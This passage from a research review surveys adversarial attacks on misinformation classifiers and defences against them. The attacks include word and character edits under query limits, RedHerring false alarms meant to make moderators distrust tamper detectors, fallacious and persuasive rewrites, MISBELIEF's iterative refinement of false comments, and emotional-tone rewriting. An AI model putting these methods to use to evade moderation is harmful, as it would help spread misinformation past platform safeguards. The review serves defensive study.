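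Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, set a limit of 50 queries, based on estimates that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day. Their method, TREPAT, splits the text into short fragments and has a language model rephrase each one, for example by simplifying it or changing its style. It then breaks each rephrasing into separate changes. If the model turns "The tap water passed all 12 safety tests" into "The drinking water got through all 12 safety checks", there are three changes to try: "tap" to "drinking", "passed" to "got through", and "tests" to "checks". TREPAT applies them one by one and keeps the five best versions at each stage. If most of the changes turn out to be unnecessary, the final text stays closer to the original.

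A simpler version submits the whole rephrased fragments. It tends to fool classifiers more often, but it alters the text more.

The attacked models were BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma, all trained as classifiers on four of the five kinds of data used for BeamAttack. One of the two versions of TREPAT had the best BODEGA score, which combines success with similarity to the original, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and data. The query limit made BeamAttack much less effective. Against BERT on long news articles, it succeeded almost every time with unlimited queries but never with 50. TREPAT succeeded 18.5% of the time, and the simpler version 30%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BeamAttack, since Przybyła and colleagues had only turned its settings down, not redesigned it to work with few queries. With 250 queries, BeamAttack was competitive again.

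A limit of 50 queries therefore gives real protection, at least for long texts, but 30% is still a lot of articles. TREPAT also needs the classifier's exact score, which a platform would normally hide. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement deliberately, to make the tool useful to people who run filters and much less useful to attackers.

*LBA* shows that an attacker can search for important words even when the classifier hides its scores. The attack first replaces words at random until the label changes, then works back towards the original text. Along the way, it counts how often a change at each position produced a wrong label and uses those counts in place of the scores. It reportedly outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

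### Language models as classifiers

Larger models aren't necessarily harder to fool. In the TREPAT tests, the Gemma classifiers weren't consistently more robust than BERT, which is much older and smaller.

Language models can also make mistakes on text whose errors were not chosen to mislead them. *perturber* (2026), which presents a standard set of 68 text alterations for testing this, cites a finding by Romanou and colleagues that altered text lowered language models' accuracy by up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single kind of alteration reversed the ranking of two models. A model that scores higher on clean text may therefore perform worse on the text people actually write.

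Some of the apparent damage can come from bad edits. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked students' answers after software had altered them. Typing errors made its marks less reliable, and synonym swaps had the largest effect. But some swaps changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, so those answers may have deserved a lower mark.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) give a counter-example in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam with 98.75% accuracy, then put a few spam messages through a fixed series of edits that replaced letters with digits, added spaces and added a polite closing phrase. The filter still caught every message it had caught before the edits. It had originally missed one message, and the digits raised that message's spam probability from near 0 to near 1. These results fit the weak effect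 of random edits in the 2018 tests. Hummel and colleagues didn't search for damaging edits, so their results are little evidence of how the filter would do against an attacker who did.

Visual formatting is a related weakness. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) found that people can recognise harmful messages in formatted text that moderation models classify as safe.

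### Do the edits spoil the text?

One objection is that the altered texts are useless to an attacker. Getting a false claim past a filter achieves nothing if the changes have turned it into nonsense or made it look so strange that nobody trusts it.

The objection is right for many word swaps. In the 2024 competition, people rated 100 successful attacks from each of the six entries, all on a fact-checking classifier trained to resist attacks. The table compares these ratings with the automatic results for the same classifier. The last column multiplies the two percentages before it to estimate how often an attack both changed the label and kept the meaning.

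| Team | Main edits | BODEGA score | Label changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alikes and split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Word swaps | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | Word swaps and deletions | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

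The automatic score ranks the entries in almost the reverse order of how often they kept the meaning. The two entries with the highest scores kept it least often, and the two with the lowest scores kept it most often. Przybyła and colleagues think the task may be part of the reason, because in fact-checking even a change from 1990 to 1991 can alter the meaning while barely affecting a similarity score. Word swaps might keep the meaning more often in film reviews or partisan news, where a single word matters less. The raters also disagreed fairly often (a kappa of 0.52), but not nearly enough to explain a gap between 99% and 7%.

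The objection is much weaker against the character attacks. In the first three rows, roughly half to two-thirds of the claims kept their meaning but were mislabeled by a classifier that had been trained to resist attacks.

Rephrasing also seems to help preserve meaning. Two linguists compared 350 of TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best rival attack. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They chose it as more natural in only 40% to 59% of cases. Both texts in each comparison had been altered, so the results don't show how many of TREPAT's texts would have passed the competition's test.

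An altered text can keep its meaning and still look suspicious, and readers may well distrust a message with oddly shaped letters. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the competition didn't measure this. In their 2018 study, Li and colleagues recruited 297 people online to label original and altered texts and mark anything that looked wrong. The participants gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They noticed 30.1% of the planted errors and 38.0% of those already in the texts.

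People expect a few typing errors in a film review or an online comment, so the errors don't stand out. They would probably stand out more in text presented as a newspaper report. Inserted spaces were the easiest edit to notice and word swaps the hardest, but word swaps are also the most likely to change the meaning. Look-alike letters are hard for readers to notice and don't change the meaning, but a simple program can find them by checking the character codes.

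### Spelling correction

The easiest defence is to correct the text before classifying it. Li and colleagues ran the texts altered by their TextBugger attack through a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft. The attack's success rate on the longer film reviews fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's. Against Google's toxicity detector, it fell from 60.1% to 35.6%.

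These are large improvements, but a spelling checker can only fix words that look wrong. It corrected fewer than 10% of TextBugger's word swaps, and an attacker who expects a checker can use more swaps.

Correcting misspellings can also remove evidence of spam. When Hummel and colleagues corrected the spam message that the filter had caught because of its digits, its spam probability fell back to near 0 and the filter missed it again. Spammers write "fr33" more often than other people do, so a spam filter may work better on the original spelling. A system could classify both versions and look more closely at any text where the labels differ.

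### Attack detectors and RedHerring

Another defence is an attack detector, a second model that judges whether somebody has tampered with a text. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three of them, which work in different ways:

- WDR removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. A separate model has learned which patterns of change are typical of attacked texts.
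- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms. If the classifier's confidence then drops by more than a set amount, it flags the text, on the theory that attacks tend to rely on rare words.
- UAPAD adds a small fixed disturbance to the text's numerical form. If this changes the label, it flags the text, because attacks usually stop as soon as they have barely crossed the threshold.

The tests used equal numbers of untouched texts and texts attacked with synonyms, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detectors were right between 55.5% and 94.1% of the time, depending on the data and the classifier.

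RedHerring attacks the detector that checks text for tampering, rather than the classifier. Rusert imagines a website where a classifier labels each post, a detector checks it for tampering, and a human moderator reviews flagged posts. The attack finds an important word in the usual way, then asks a language model for an extra word to put next to it, looking for one that sets off the detector while the classifier's label stays correct. The moderator then sees an alarm about a post that the classifier got right. After enough of these alarms, the moderator may start to ignore the detector, or the company may switch it off, which makes ordinary attacks easier.

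In tests on news texts and film reviews, RedHerring lowered the accuracy of the detectors WDR and UAPAD by an average of about 39 points and that of FGWS by about 62. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, because the attack rejects any word that would make them fail. In one test on 1,000 news texts, FGWS flagged 685, compared with about 180 before the attack, and the classifier was right about 673 of those.

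Rusert counts all of these as false alarms, which is debatable. Somebody did tamper with the texts, so a detector that flags them is wrong only if it is meant to report just the tampering that fools the classifier. This distinction makes little difference to a moderator with hundreds of extra posts to check.

Three people also judged whether texts had been attacked, after seeing the labels from both models. They agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts with ordinary synonym attacks and 41% of RedHerring texts. These results support the idea that the attack makes detectors look unreliable, but the test used only 40 texts of each kind, and the three people agreed with one another only moderately well (a kappa of 0.31). Nobody measured whether moderators stop trusting a detector over weeks of use, which is the attack's goal.

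Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts raised its accuracy on new ones only from 3–11% to 12–16%. Rusert's confidence check, a simpler remedy, worked better. It ignores the detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence in its label is very high, because ordinary attacks tend to leave that confidence low and RedHerring doesn't. With the cut-off at about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on altered news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary synonym attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The check would fail against an attack that kept altering the text after the label changed, until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was high.

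## Attacks through flawed reasoning

A flawed reasoning attack gives a classifier a text whose conclusion does not follow from the reasons given. The spelling can be perfect and every stated fact true.

### What makes an argument a fallacy

A fallacy is an argument whose premises don't support its conclusion, even if they seem to. Nearly all everyday arguments leave some doubt about their conclusions, so doubt alone doesn't make an argument fallacious. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) distinguishes fallacies from good arguments using the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton, who described everyday arguments as instances of common patterns called schemes. Each scheme has critical questions that a good argument must be able to answer. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person is an expert in the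 relevant field. An argument about the climate passes if it cites a climatologist, but is a fallacy if it cites a talk-show host instead.

The difference is easier to see in four comments under the report that the town's tap water passed all 12 safety tests.

| Comment | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My dentist doesn't trust the tests, so they must be wrong." | Fallacy | Dentists aren't experts in testing water. |
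| "Three of the 12 tests failed, so the report is wrong." | False premise | The conclusion would follow if three tests had failed. |
| "The town hall needs a new roof." | Irrelevant remark | It makes no argument about the water. |
| "The tests covered one week, so the water could be worse at other times." | Weak but legitimate argument | If the tests did cover only a week, that is some reason for caution. |

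An irrelevant remark becomes a fallacy when someone offers it as a reason, as in "They can't even fix the roof, so the tests must be wrong."

These distinctions affect what a successful attack shows. If the comment about three failed tests changes a classifier's label, the classifier may just have accepted a fact it couldn't check. That wouldn't be evidence that bad reasoning misled it.

### A false dichotomy and a false cause

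A false dichotomy, also called a false dilemma, presents two options as if there were no others: "Either the town tested every tap or the tests mean nothing. It didn't test every tap, so the tests mean nothing." The argument lacks a reason to rule out everything in between. For example, the town could learn a lot about its water by testing a well-chosen sample of taps.

This fallacy doesn't fit the definition well because its logic is valid. If one of two options must be true and the first is false, the second does follow. The error is the false premise that only two options exist. People still call it a fallacy, presumably because that premise often goes unstated and is easy to overlook.

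A false cause argument treats one event as the cause of another without enough evidence: "The town switched to a new reservoir in May, and more people had stomach trouble in June. The new water is making us ill." The first sentence could be true, but the argument includes no evidence that illness wouldn't have increased anyway. If a neighbouring town that kept its old reservoir had the same increase, the argument would be much weaker.

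### How people and language models write fallacies

Researchers originally collected fallacious news comments to train fallacy detectors, not to attack fake-news classifiers. For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 people to write comments under 648 news articles. Each writer received an article and was asked either to commit one of eight fallacies or to write a comment without one. GPT-4 suggested improvements, but the writers had to type the final text themselves, and they followed the suggestions completely in only 3% of comments. Of the 7,706 comments collected, 4,576 carry a fallacy label.

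Assigning the fallacy in advance saves researchers from searching through thousands of ordinary comments, but the writer may not produce the assigned fallacy. Two linguists checked 237 of the comments and found 12 that resembled fallacies but were valid arguments. The linguists also disagreed fairly often (average kappa of 0.47), mostly about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all.

A language model can now do the writing. The usual procedure has three steps:

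1. Choose a claim to support or attack, and a type of fallacy.
2. Have a language model write an argument of that type.
3. Check that the argument commits the intended fallacy and that the correct label hasn't changed.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used a version of this procedure to produce 19,492 arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. One program collected true facts from Wikipedia, and a language model invented false ones. Ten writing agents, each using a different fallacy, then turned these true and false facts into arguments. A checking agent sent back any argument that didn't fit its intended fallacy. The checking agent's judgements matched those of a five-person panel more than 95% of the time. The labels stayed correct because an argument can't change the right answer to a factual question.

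In the test, a model first had to answer the question correctly. It then saw the false claim without any supporting argument, and the test continued only if the model didn't accept it. Finally, the model read up to three fallacious arguments for the claim. Shen and colleagues measured resistance as the share of the remaining cases in which the model still avoided the wrong answer.

Larger models resisted flawed reasoning better. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, average resistance rose from 59.75% for the smallest to 77.17% for the largest. But the largest scored only 29.4% against equivocation, which uses one word in two senses: "The tests found that our water is hard. Hard things chip teeth. So our water chips teeth." All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

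Showing the bare claim first is a good precaution because it removes models that would accept the claim without any argument. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the fallacy, because the arguments also contain invented facts. A model that accepted the claim after seeing the argument may have responded only to those facts. To find out, Shen and colleagues would have needed to put the same invented facts into well-reasoned arguments and compare the results.

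### Rewriting claims with persuasion techniques

An attacker can also rewrite the claim itself. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, João Leite and three colleagues at the University of Sheffield had a small language model reword true and false claims using 23 persuasion techniques, and told it not to add or change any facts. They then checked whether the reworded claims kept their original true or false labels, and dropped the eight techniques that failed this check too often.

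Many of the 23 techniques aren't errors of reasoning. The table groups them by how they mainly work, though a few fit more than one row. The last two columns give the average evasion rate of the techniques that remained. This rate is the share of false claims that the classifier originally caught but labelled true after the rewrite. The first number in each pair is for FEVER, a collection of short claims, and the second is for FEVEROUS, which has longer claims with more evidence.

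| Main effect | Kept | Dropped | Evasion without evidence | Evasion with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of reasoning | Appeals to authority, popularity and hypocrisy; guilt by association; casting doubt; red herring; whataboutism | False dilemma; blaming a single cause; predicting extreme consequences; straw man; questioning the reputation | 25%, 27% | 3%, 3% |
| Emotion or identity | Flag waving; appeal to values; loaded language; name calling | Appeal to fear; appeal to time | 38%, 40% | 7%, 4% |
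| Wording | Vagueness; repetition; slogan; phrases that shut down discussion | Exaggeration or minimisation | 46%, 41% | 18%, 11% |

The dropped techniques include some of the clearest errors of reasoning, so the experiment has no results for false dilemmas or for the technique closest to false cause. Only 56.67% of the claims rewritten as false dilemmas kept their label, and only 16.67% of those rewritten as straw men, which misrepresent a position to make it easier to attack. These rewrites can lose the original claim. For example, if a language model turns the water claim into "Either we trust the tests or we give up on clean water", the sentence no longer includes the claim that the water passed.

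The remaining errors of reasoning had little effect once the classifier had the right evidence. An irrelevant topic or an accusation of hypocrisy doesn't remove the contradiction between the claim and the evidence, but vagueness can remove at least part of it. In one false claim, a bird's eggs took 50 days to hatch, while the figure in the evidence was about 30. The classifier accepted the claim after a rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months". Vague rewrites had the highest evasion rate on FEVER with evidence, at 38%.

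Leite and colleagues compared two attackers. One picks a technique at random, while the other tries all fifteen on each claim and keeps the version that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer. This worst-case attacker needs to see the classifier's scores. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, one of three language models they trained as classifiers.

| Test | No attack | Strongest simpler attack | Random technique | Worst-case technique |
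|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | 81.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 4.3% |
| FEVER, with evidence | 94.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| FEVEROUS, claim only | 64.1% | 62.9% | 57.5% | 1.0% |
| FEVEROUS, with evidence | 89.4% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |

The simpler attacks were synonym swaps, typing errors, swapped words, paraphrases, informal rewrites, and translation into German and back.

The worst-case results probably overstate the damage. On average, a rewrite had a 90.22% chance of keeping its label. If those chances were independent, only 0.9022¹⁵, or about 21%, of claims would keep their label in all fifteen versions. For the other 79%, the attacker could choose a version that had become too vague to judge or had changed from false to true. The classifier could output only "true" or "false", so it had no label for vague claims.

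Random techniques also caused errors mostly in the less obvious direction, with true claims judged false. When the classifier had evidence, it accepted only 7.0% of the false claims it had previously caught on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS, but rejected 39.2% and 44.9% of the true claims it had previously accepted. Some of these errors are debatable, because the annotators judged only the central fact, while a strict classifier could reasonably reject a claim over its other details. For example, if a rewrite says that everyone is celebrating the water tests, the evidence may confirm the tests but not the celebrations.

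A fact-checking system also has to find its evidence, and persuasive wording can interfere with the search. Leite and colleagues measured recall, the share of the right evidence that appears in the top five results. A randomly chosen technique lowered the recall of a keyword search by 0.174 on FEVER and 0.159 on FEVEROUS. Recall fell less for a search that compares meanings, by 0.080 and 0.121. Vagueness was again the most damaging technique, lowering recall by an average of 0.54 for the keyword search and 0.44 for the search that compares meanings. Changing "Thanksgiving" to "holiday season", for example, removes the word that would have led to the right page. Repetition hardly affected the search, because it mostly adds words already in the claim.

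The worst-case attacker reduced recall to 0.090 or less in every test. A real system could therefore miss the evidence on a vague claim and then misjudge the claim without it. These results show a weakness to missing detail, but they provide very little evidence about fallacies.

### Attacks that remove the flaws

In two experiments, attacks became stronger as language models removed visible flaws. This suggests that bad reasoning was not what fooled the classifiers, because repairing it should otherwise have weakened the attacks.

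Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, present MISBELIEF, a system in which GPT-4.1 plays three roles. A planner drafts comments that hint that a false claim is true. A reviewer assesses whether each comment seems authentic, a refiner rewrites it to address the reviewer's doubts, and these two steps repeat. The researchers made 4,800 false claims this way and asked seven models (counting one twice, with and without its reasoning mode) to rate how strongly they believed each claim from 1 to 5.

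The first drafts could contain obvious inventions and gaps in logic, and they hardly worked. For the claims that were hardest to recognise as false, GPT-5's average belief was 1.94 with no comments and 1.72 with the drafts. It rose to 3.57 after one round of revision and 3.91 after three. Across all models, the refined comments raised belief by an average of 93.0%. That percentage depends on how the scale is numbered, and this one starts at 1, so GPT-5's rise from well below the midpoint to well above it is more useful.

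Reasoning didn't protect the models. Qwen-turbo gave the hardest claims an average score of 4.05 with reasoning switched on and 3.36 with it switched off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they are given and prioritize coherence over prior knowledge. If so, a coherent argument from false premises is more likely to mislead them than a fallacious one.

Besides changing the logic, three rounds of revision lengthened the average comment from 22.7 to 50.6 words. The share that mentioned a date rose from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share that named one of five major news outlets rose from 0.8% to 26.5%. The models may have relied on these apparent sources, which was not obviously unreasonable, because they could not check the evidence and human experts rated it 3.79 out of 5 for credibility.

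*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) describes SALF, a system that sets a fake news generator against a detector that looks for bad reasoning. Language models debate whether a fake news item is true, making opening statements, questioning each other and summing up, and another model judges the debate. The generator then revises the item to remove the logical and factual flaws that the debate exposed.

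The revised items also fooled detectors that hadn't taken part in the debate. Across five detectors, F1 for the "fake" class fell by an average of 53.4% on Chinese social media posts and 34.2% on English celebrity news. Detectors that relied only on a large language model did worst. DeepSeek V3's score on the Chinese posts fell from 0.723 to 0.112, while that of ENDEF, a smaller specialised model, fell from 0.711 to 0.495. People also had more trouble with the revised items. Evaluators found that 98% of the revised items had kept their meaning.

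The published example suggests that this result may come from changes in style rather than from detectors recognizing bad logic. It is a piece of celebrity gossip with hardly any argument in it. The revision changed "flew" to "traveled", toned down the description of an outburst and added the word "reportedly". These changes make the text sound more like professional journalism but don't repair any reasoning. Tian and colleagues don't separate the effect of better logic from that of better style.

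Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that flaws in reasoning themselves mislead classifiers. A fallacious comment could still mislead them through its conclusion or the facts and sources it cites. Tong and colleagues didn't compare their flawed-reasoning comments with sound arguments for the same conclusion, so their results don't show whether the fallacies had any effect.

### Can classifiers tell good arguments from bad ones?

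A classifier that doesn't process an argument's logic can be misled only by the argument's wording or conclusion. Tests of fallacy detectors give the most direct evidence of whether classifiers process logic, although these detectors have a different task from fake-news classifiers.

The best model trained on CoCoLoFa had an F1 of 0.86 for detecting fallacious comments in that collection. But on 500 real comments from the *New York Times*, the best F1 was only 0.34 when Yeh and colleagues counted just the eight fallacies in their collection, and 0.61 when they counted other fallacies as well.

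Singh, Pathak and Singh explain why the first kind of test can be too easy. In CoCoLoFa and three similar collections, the comments without fallacies are mostly bare opinions, fragments, or arguments of unrelated types. Only 3 of the 183 such comments that the researchers sampled were good arguments that followed the same scheme as one of the fallacies. A detector could therefore score well by recognising appeals to authority, for example, without checking whether the authority was qualified.

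To test this, they had a language model write two sound arguments on the topic of each fallacious comment, one using the same scheme as the fallacy and one using a different scheme. For example, if the original comment cites a dentist on water safety, the matching argument might cite a water chemist, while the other might warn, with good evidence, that one leak will lead to more.

A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's non-fallacious comments but 58.9% of the matching sound arguments. When the argument used a different scheme, the classifier predicted the fallacy related to that scheme 85.9% of the time and the original fallacy 0.4%. It recognised the kind of argument but not whether it was sound. Three human judges confirmed that 67 of 72 matching arguments were valid, so faulty test items can't explain most of the result.

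Inconsistent definitions might explain some of it. Yeh and colleagues define an appeal to authority as relying on an expert's word without other evidence, even when the expert is genuine. By that definition, an argument that rests entirely on a water chemist's word is a fallacy, and a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa would be right to flag it. However, this affects only one of the eight fallacy types.

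Large language models showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 37.6% of the matching sound arguments when it had to choose a fallacy type or "none", compared with 24.1% of the ordinary comments. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether each text was fallacious, Sonnet 5 and the two other language models flagged the sound arguments less often than the ordinary comments. These models may therefore be better at judging arguments than the first test suggests. They also had to answer without working through the argument first, which probably made them less accurate.

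The new arguments didn't reuse the original wording, so recognising a scheme takes more than matching copied phrases. But it may still depend on typical vocabulary, such as "experts say" or "natural". *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) aims to rely more on an argument's structure by having language models extract logical patterns from known fallacies and use them to classify new ones. The patterns all come from one collection of fairly simple sentences, so they may not cover the arguments people make in long discussions.

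A fake-news classifier is even less likely to learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, because its training labels concern the news item. If it has learned to treat comments that express doubt as a sign of fake news, a water chemist's sound objection may have the same effect on its output as a comment that only cites a dentist's doubts.

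## Attacks through emotional narratives

In an emotional narrative attack, the attacker tries to change a classifier's label by using fear, anger, sympathy, conspiracy or a personal story, or by changing a text's emotional tone. A language model can rewrite the text in seconds, but it is harder to make sure that the rewrite changes the emotion without changing the facts.

### Sentiment, emotion, loaded wording and narrative

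Sentiment is whether the overall tone of a text is positive, negative or neutral. Emotion is more specific, since fear and anger are both negative but different feelings. Loaded words carry approval or disapproval along with their literal meaning. A narrative tells events as a story, usually with a problem and an outcome. An attacker can change each of these in a short report without changing its claims.

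| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "A water pipe leaked on Monday. The town then tested the tap water, which passed all 12 safety tests." |
| Positive sentiment | "Good news after Monday's water pipe leak: the town tested the tap water, and it passed all 12 safety tests." |
| Fear | "It's scary that a water pipe leaked on Monday, even if the town then tested the tap water and it passed all 12 safety tests." |
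| Loaded wording | "A wretched water pipe leaked on Monday. The town then tested our precious tap water, which passed all 12 safety tests." |
| Narrative | "On Monday, a water pipe leaked. Was the tap water still safe? The town ran 12 safety tests, and the water passed every one." |
| Narrative with new facts | "On Monday, a water pipe leaked. Anna, who has a new baby, didn't dare turn on the tap until the water had passed all 12 safety tests." |

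Only the last version adds facts: Anna, her baby and what she did. A story needs characters and a plain report often has none, so a language model may invent them. Word choice can also add facts. "Burst" describes a worse accident than "leaked", and "sailed through" instead of "passed" suggests that the results were well within the limits.

Sentiment and style also tend to change together. *Truth over Tricks* measures sentiment on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and separately classifies style as subjective or neutral. The word "wretched" makes the report both more negative and more subjective, so if it changes a classifier's label, either feature could be the cause.

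### Adding emotion and removing it

An attacker can add emotion to a false text to make it more persuasive to readers, or to a true text to make a classifier flag it as fake. Wei and colleagues list the first among the uses of language models.

The opposite attack removes emotion so that a false text resembles sober reporting. For example, "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" becomes "The consumption of orange juice is fatal," which is just as false but drops the all-caps word and the exclamation mark.

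As Spitale and Germani point out, such a change may also make the text less persuasive.

### News articles in a different tone

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested changes in both directions and proposed a defence called AdSent. They instructed a language model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone while keeping every fact and the original length. The test articles came from two collections, PolitiFact (90 articles, mainly political) and GossipCop (1,584, about celebrities). Half of each collection was fake.

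An expert in misinformation compared 30 of the rewritten political articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting altered quotations. These samples are very small. Even if a quarter of all neutral rewrites changed a fact, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. A language model's verdicts on the same pairs agreed fairly well with the expert's (a kappa of 0.66), but Tahmasebi and colleagues don't consider the model reliable enough to replace human checks.

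Earlier research had linked negative sentiment with fake news and positive sentiment with true news, so the researchers' first attack made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. The table shows macro-F1 before and after the attack.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on news articles | 0.81 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.58 |
| SheepDog, trained to resist changes of style | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
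| Llama 3.1 8B, with no training for the task | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with no training for the task | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.41 |

The scores of the two general language models fell least, but they also started closest to 0.50, which is about what guessing would score. Some of the other models' losses may not be real errors, because the attack rewrote every real article in a negative tone, the tone that most often changed the facts. If a rewrite attributes an invented statement to a politician, a detector is arguably right to label the article fake.

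### Why a neutral article can look real

The researchers then gave all the articles the same tone and recorded how Llama's labels changed. The original guess about positive and negative sentiment was wrong. The percentages below come from their counts for GossipCop.

| Version | Real articles labelled real | Fake articles labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 66% |
| Positive | 49% | 45% |
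| Negative | 46% | 36% |
| Neutral | 80% | 75% |

Positive and negative rewriting both made Llama much more likely to call an article fake, whether or not it was. Of the real articles it had originally labelled correctly, it called 41% fake after positive rewriting and 47% after negative rewriting, but only 13% after neutral rewriting. Of the fake articles it had originally labelled correctly, it called 48% real after neutral rewriting, compared with 10% after positive rewriting and 13% after negative rewriting. The political articles showed the same pattern, though the sample was tiny. Of the 22 fake ones Llama had originally labelled correctly, it called ten real after neutral rewriting, four after positive rewriting and two after negative rewriting.

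Adding emotion to fake articles mostly made them easier for the classifier to detect. Llama missed 525 fake celebrity articles in their original form, but caught 197 of them after positive rewriting and 272 after negative rewriting. This supports the idea that an attacker has to choose between moving readers and getting past the classifier, at least with this model.

A language model produced all three versions, so rewriting alone can't explain why the labels moved in opposite directions. Tahmasebi and colleagues also took the positive, negative and neutral versions of the political articles and rewrote them all again in a neutral tone. Llama's scores on these rewrites stayed within two points (out of 100) of its score on the first neutral set, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the tone an article started with.

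They suggest that tone works as a clue because serious news outlets try to report neutrally, while fake news often uses emotion to persuade.

However, not every detector tends to label neutral text real. On the neutral celebrity articles, Qwen labelled 99% of the real items real and caught under 4% of the fakes, whereas SheepDog labelled 96% of the fakes and 93% of the real articles fake. An attacker who neutralised a fake article would therefore usually have evaded Qwen but rarely SheepDog. Real celebrity news is seldom neutral, so a detector trained on it may learn to associate neutral prose with fakes.

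### Training on neutral text

AdSent removes the clue altogether. It works in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone.
2. The developers train Llama 3.1 8B to label these neutral articles as real or fake.
3. When a new article arrives, the language model first rewrites it neutrally, and the trained classifier labels that version.

On neutral test articles, AdSent had a macro-F1 of 0.88 for PolitiFact and 0.78 for GossipCop, compared with SheepDog's 0.83 and 0.40. It matched SheepDog on the original political articles, where both scored 0.90. However, AdSent adds a rewriting step for every article, which takes time and could introduce errors.

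AdSent was the only detector in the comparison trained on neutral articles, and its Llama model is far larger than SheepDog's RoBERTa model. The researchers didn't test a Llama model trained on the original articles, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the neutral text rather than the larger model.

They also tested AdSent against a writing-style attack from the research that introduced SheepDog. This attack rewrites real news in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*, and fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. AdSent scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on the four versions, and SheepDog between 0.80 and 0.82, although SheepDog's developers had trained it for this attack. With only 90 articles, the difference is four or five correct labels, but it appeared in all four versions. Tabloid style and emotional tone overlap considerably, so a defence against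 one could plausibly help with the other.

Finally, the researchers trained SheepDog and AdSent on PolitiFact and tested them on LUN, a collection that counts satire, hoaxes and propaganda as fake. SheepDog scored 0.66 on the original articles and 0.60 on neutral versions. AdSent scored higher on both, and its score fell less when the tone changed.

### Joyful and angry rewrites

Guo, He and colleagues (2026) later tested particular emotions rather than the broad categories of positive and negative. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, they had GPT-4o rewrite test articles from the same three collections to express joy, happiness, sadness or anger.

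On PolitiFact, SheepDog's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.2% with anger, 79.9% with sadness, 76.1% with joy and 71.7% with happiness. Anger may have lowered accuracy the least because political news is often angry already. But joy and happiness are nearly the same emotion, and the gap between them is about four articles out of 90, so differences this small probably mean little. On LUN, accuracy fell from 92.6% to between 85.9% and 88.4%.

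On GossipCop, SheepDog never lost more than 1.3 points. Guo and colleagues think rewriting changes celebrity news less because it is already so emotional. Another possibility is that errors cancelled out, because they gave real and fake articles the same emotion. A detector that labelled more articles as fake would wrongly flag more real articles but also catch more fakes. This happened to Llama in the AdSent tests. When the GossipCop articles were rewritten to sound negative, its macro-F1 was almost unchanged at 0.54, even though it mislabelled 299 real articles it had previously labelled correctly. An overall score can therefore hide a large effect of emotion, and Guo and colleagues don't give separate error rates for real and fake articles.

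Guo and colleagues also assume that a rewritten article keeps the label of its original, although a rewrite could add false details to a true report. They looked at some of the rewritten articles and found the main claims "generally preserved", but they give no figure. They named only the emotion in their instruction to GPT-4o and did not ask it to keep the facts. Tahmasebi and colleagues did ask for this and still found altered facts in three of ten negative articles. The reported losses are therefore probably somewhat too high. Guo and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail, and say that checking every article by hand would take too much work.

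Their proposed defence gives the detector background information along with the article, and the detector learns how much weight to give that background. Compared with SheepDog, this raised accuracy on the rewritten political articles by up to 3.9 points, but lowered it by 0.7 points for the angry rewrites. GPT-4o wrote the background from the original article, but a platform under attack would normally have only the rewritten version, so even these modest gains may be hard to reproduce.

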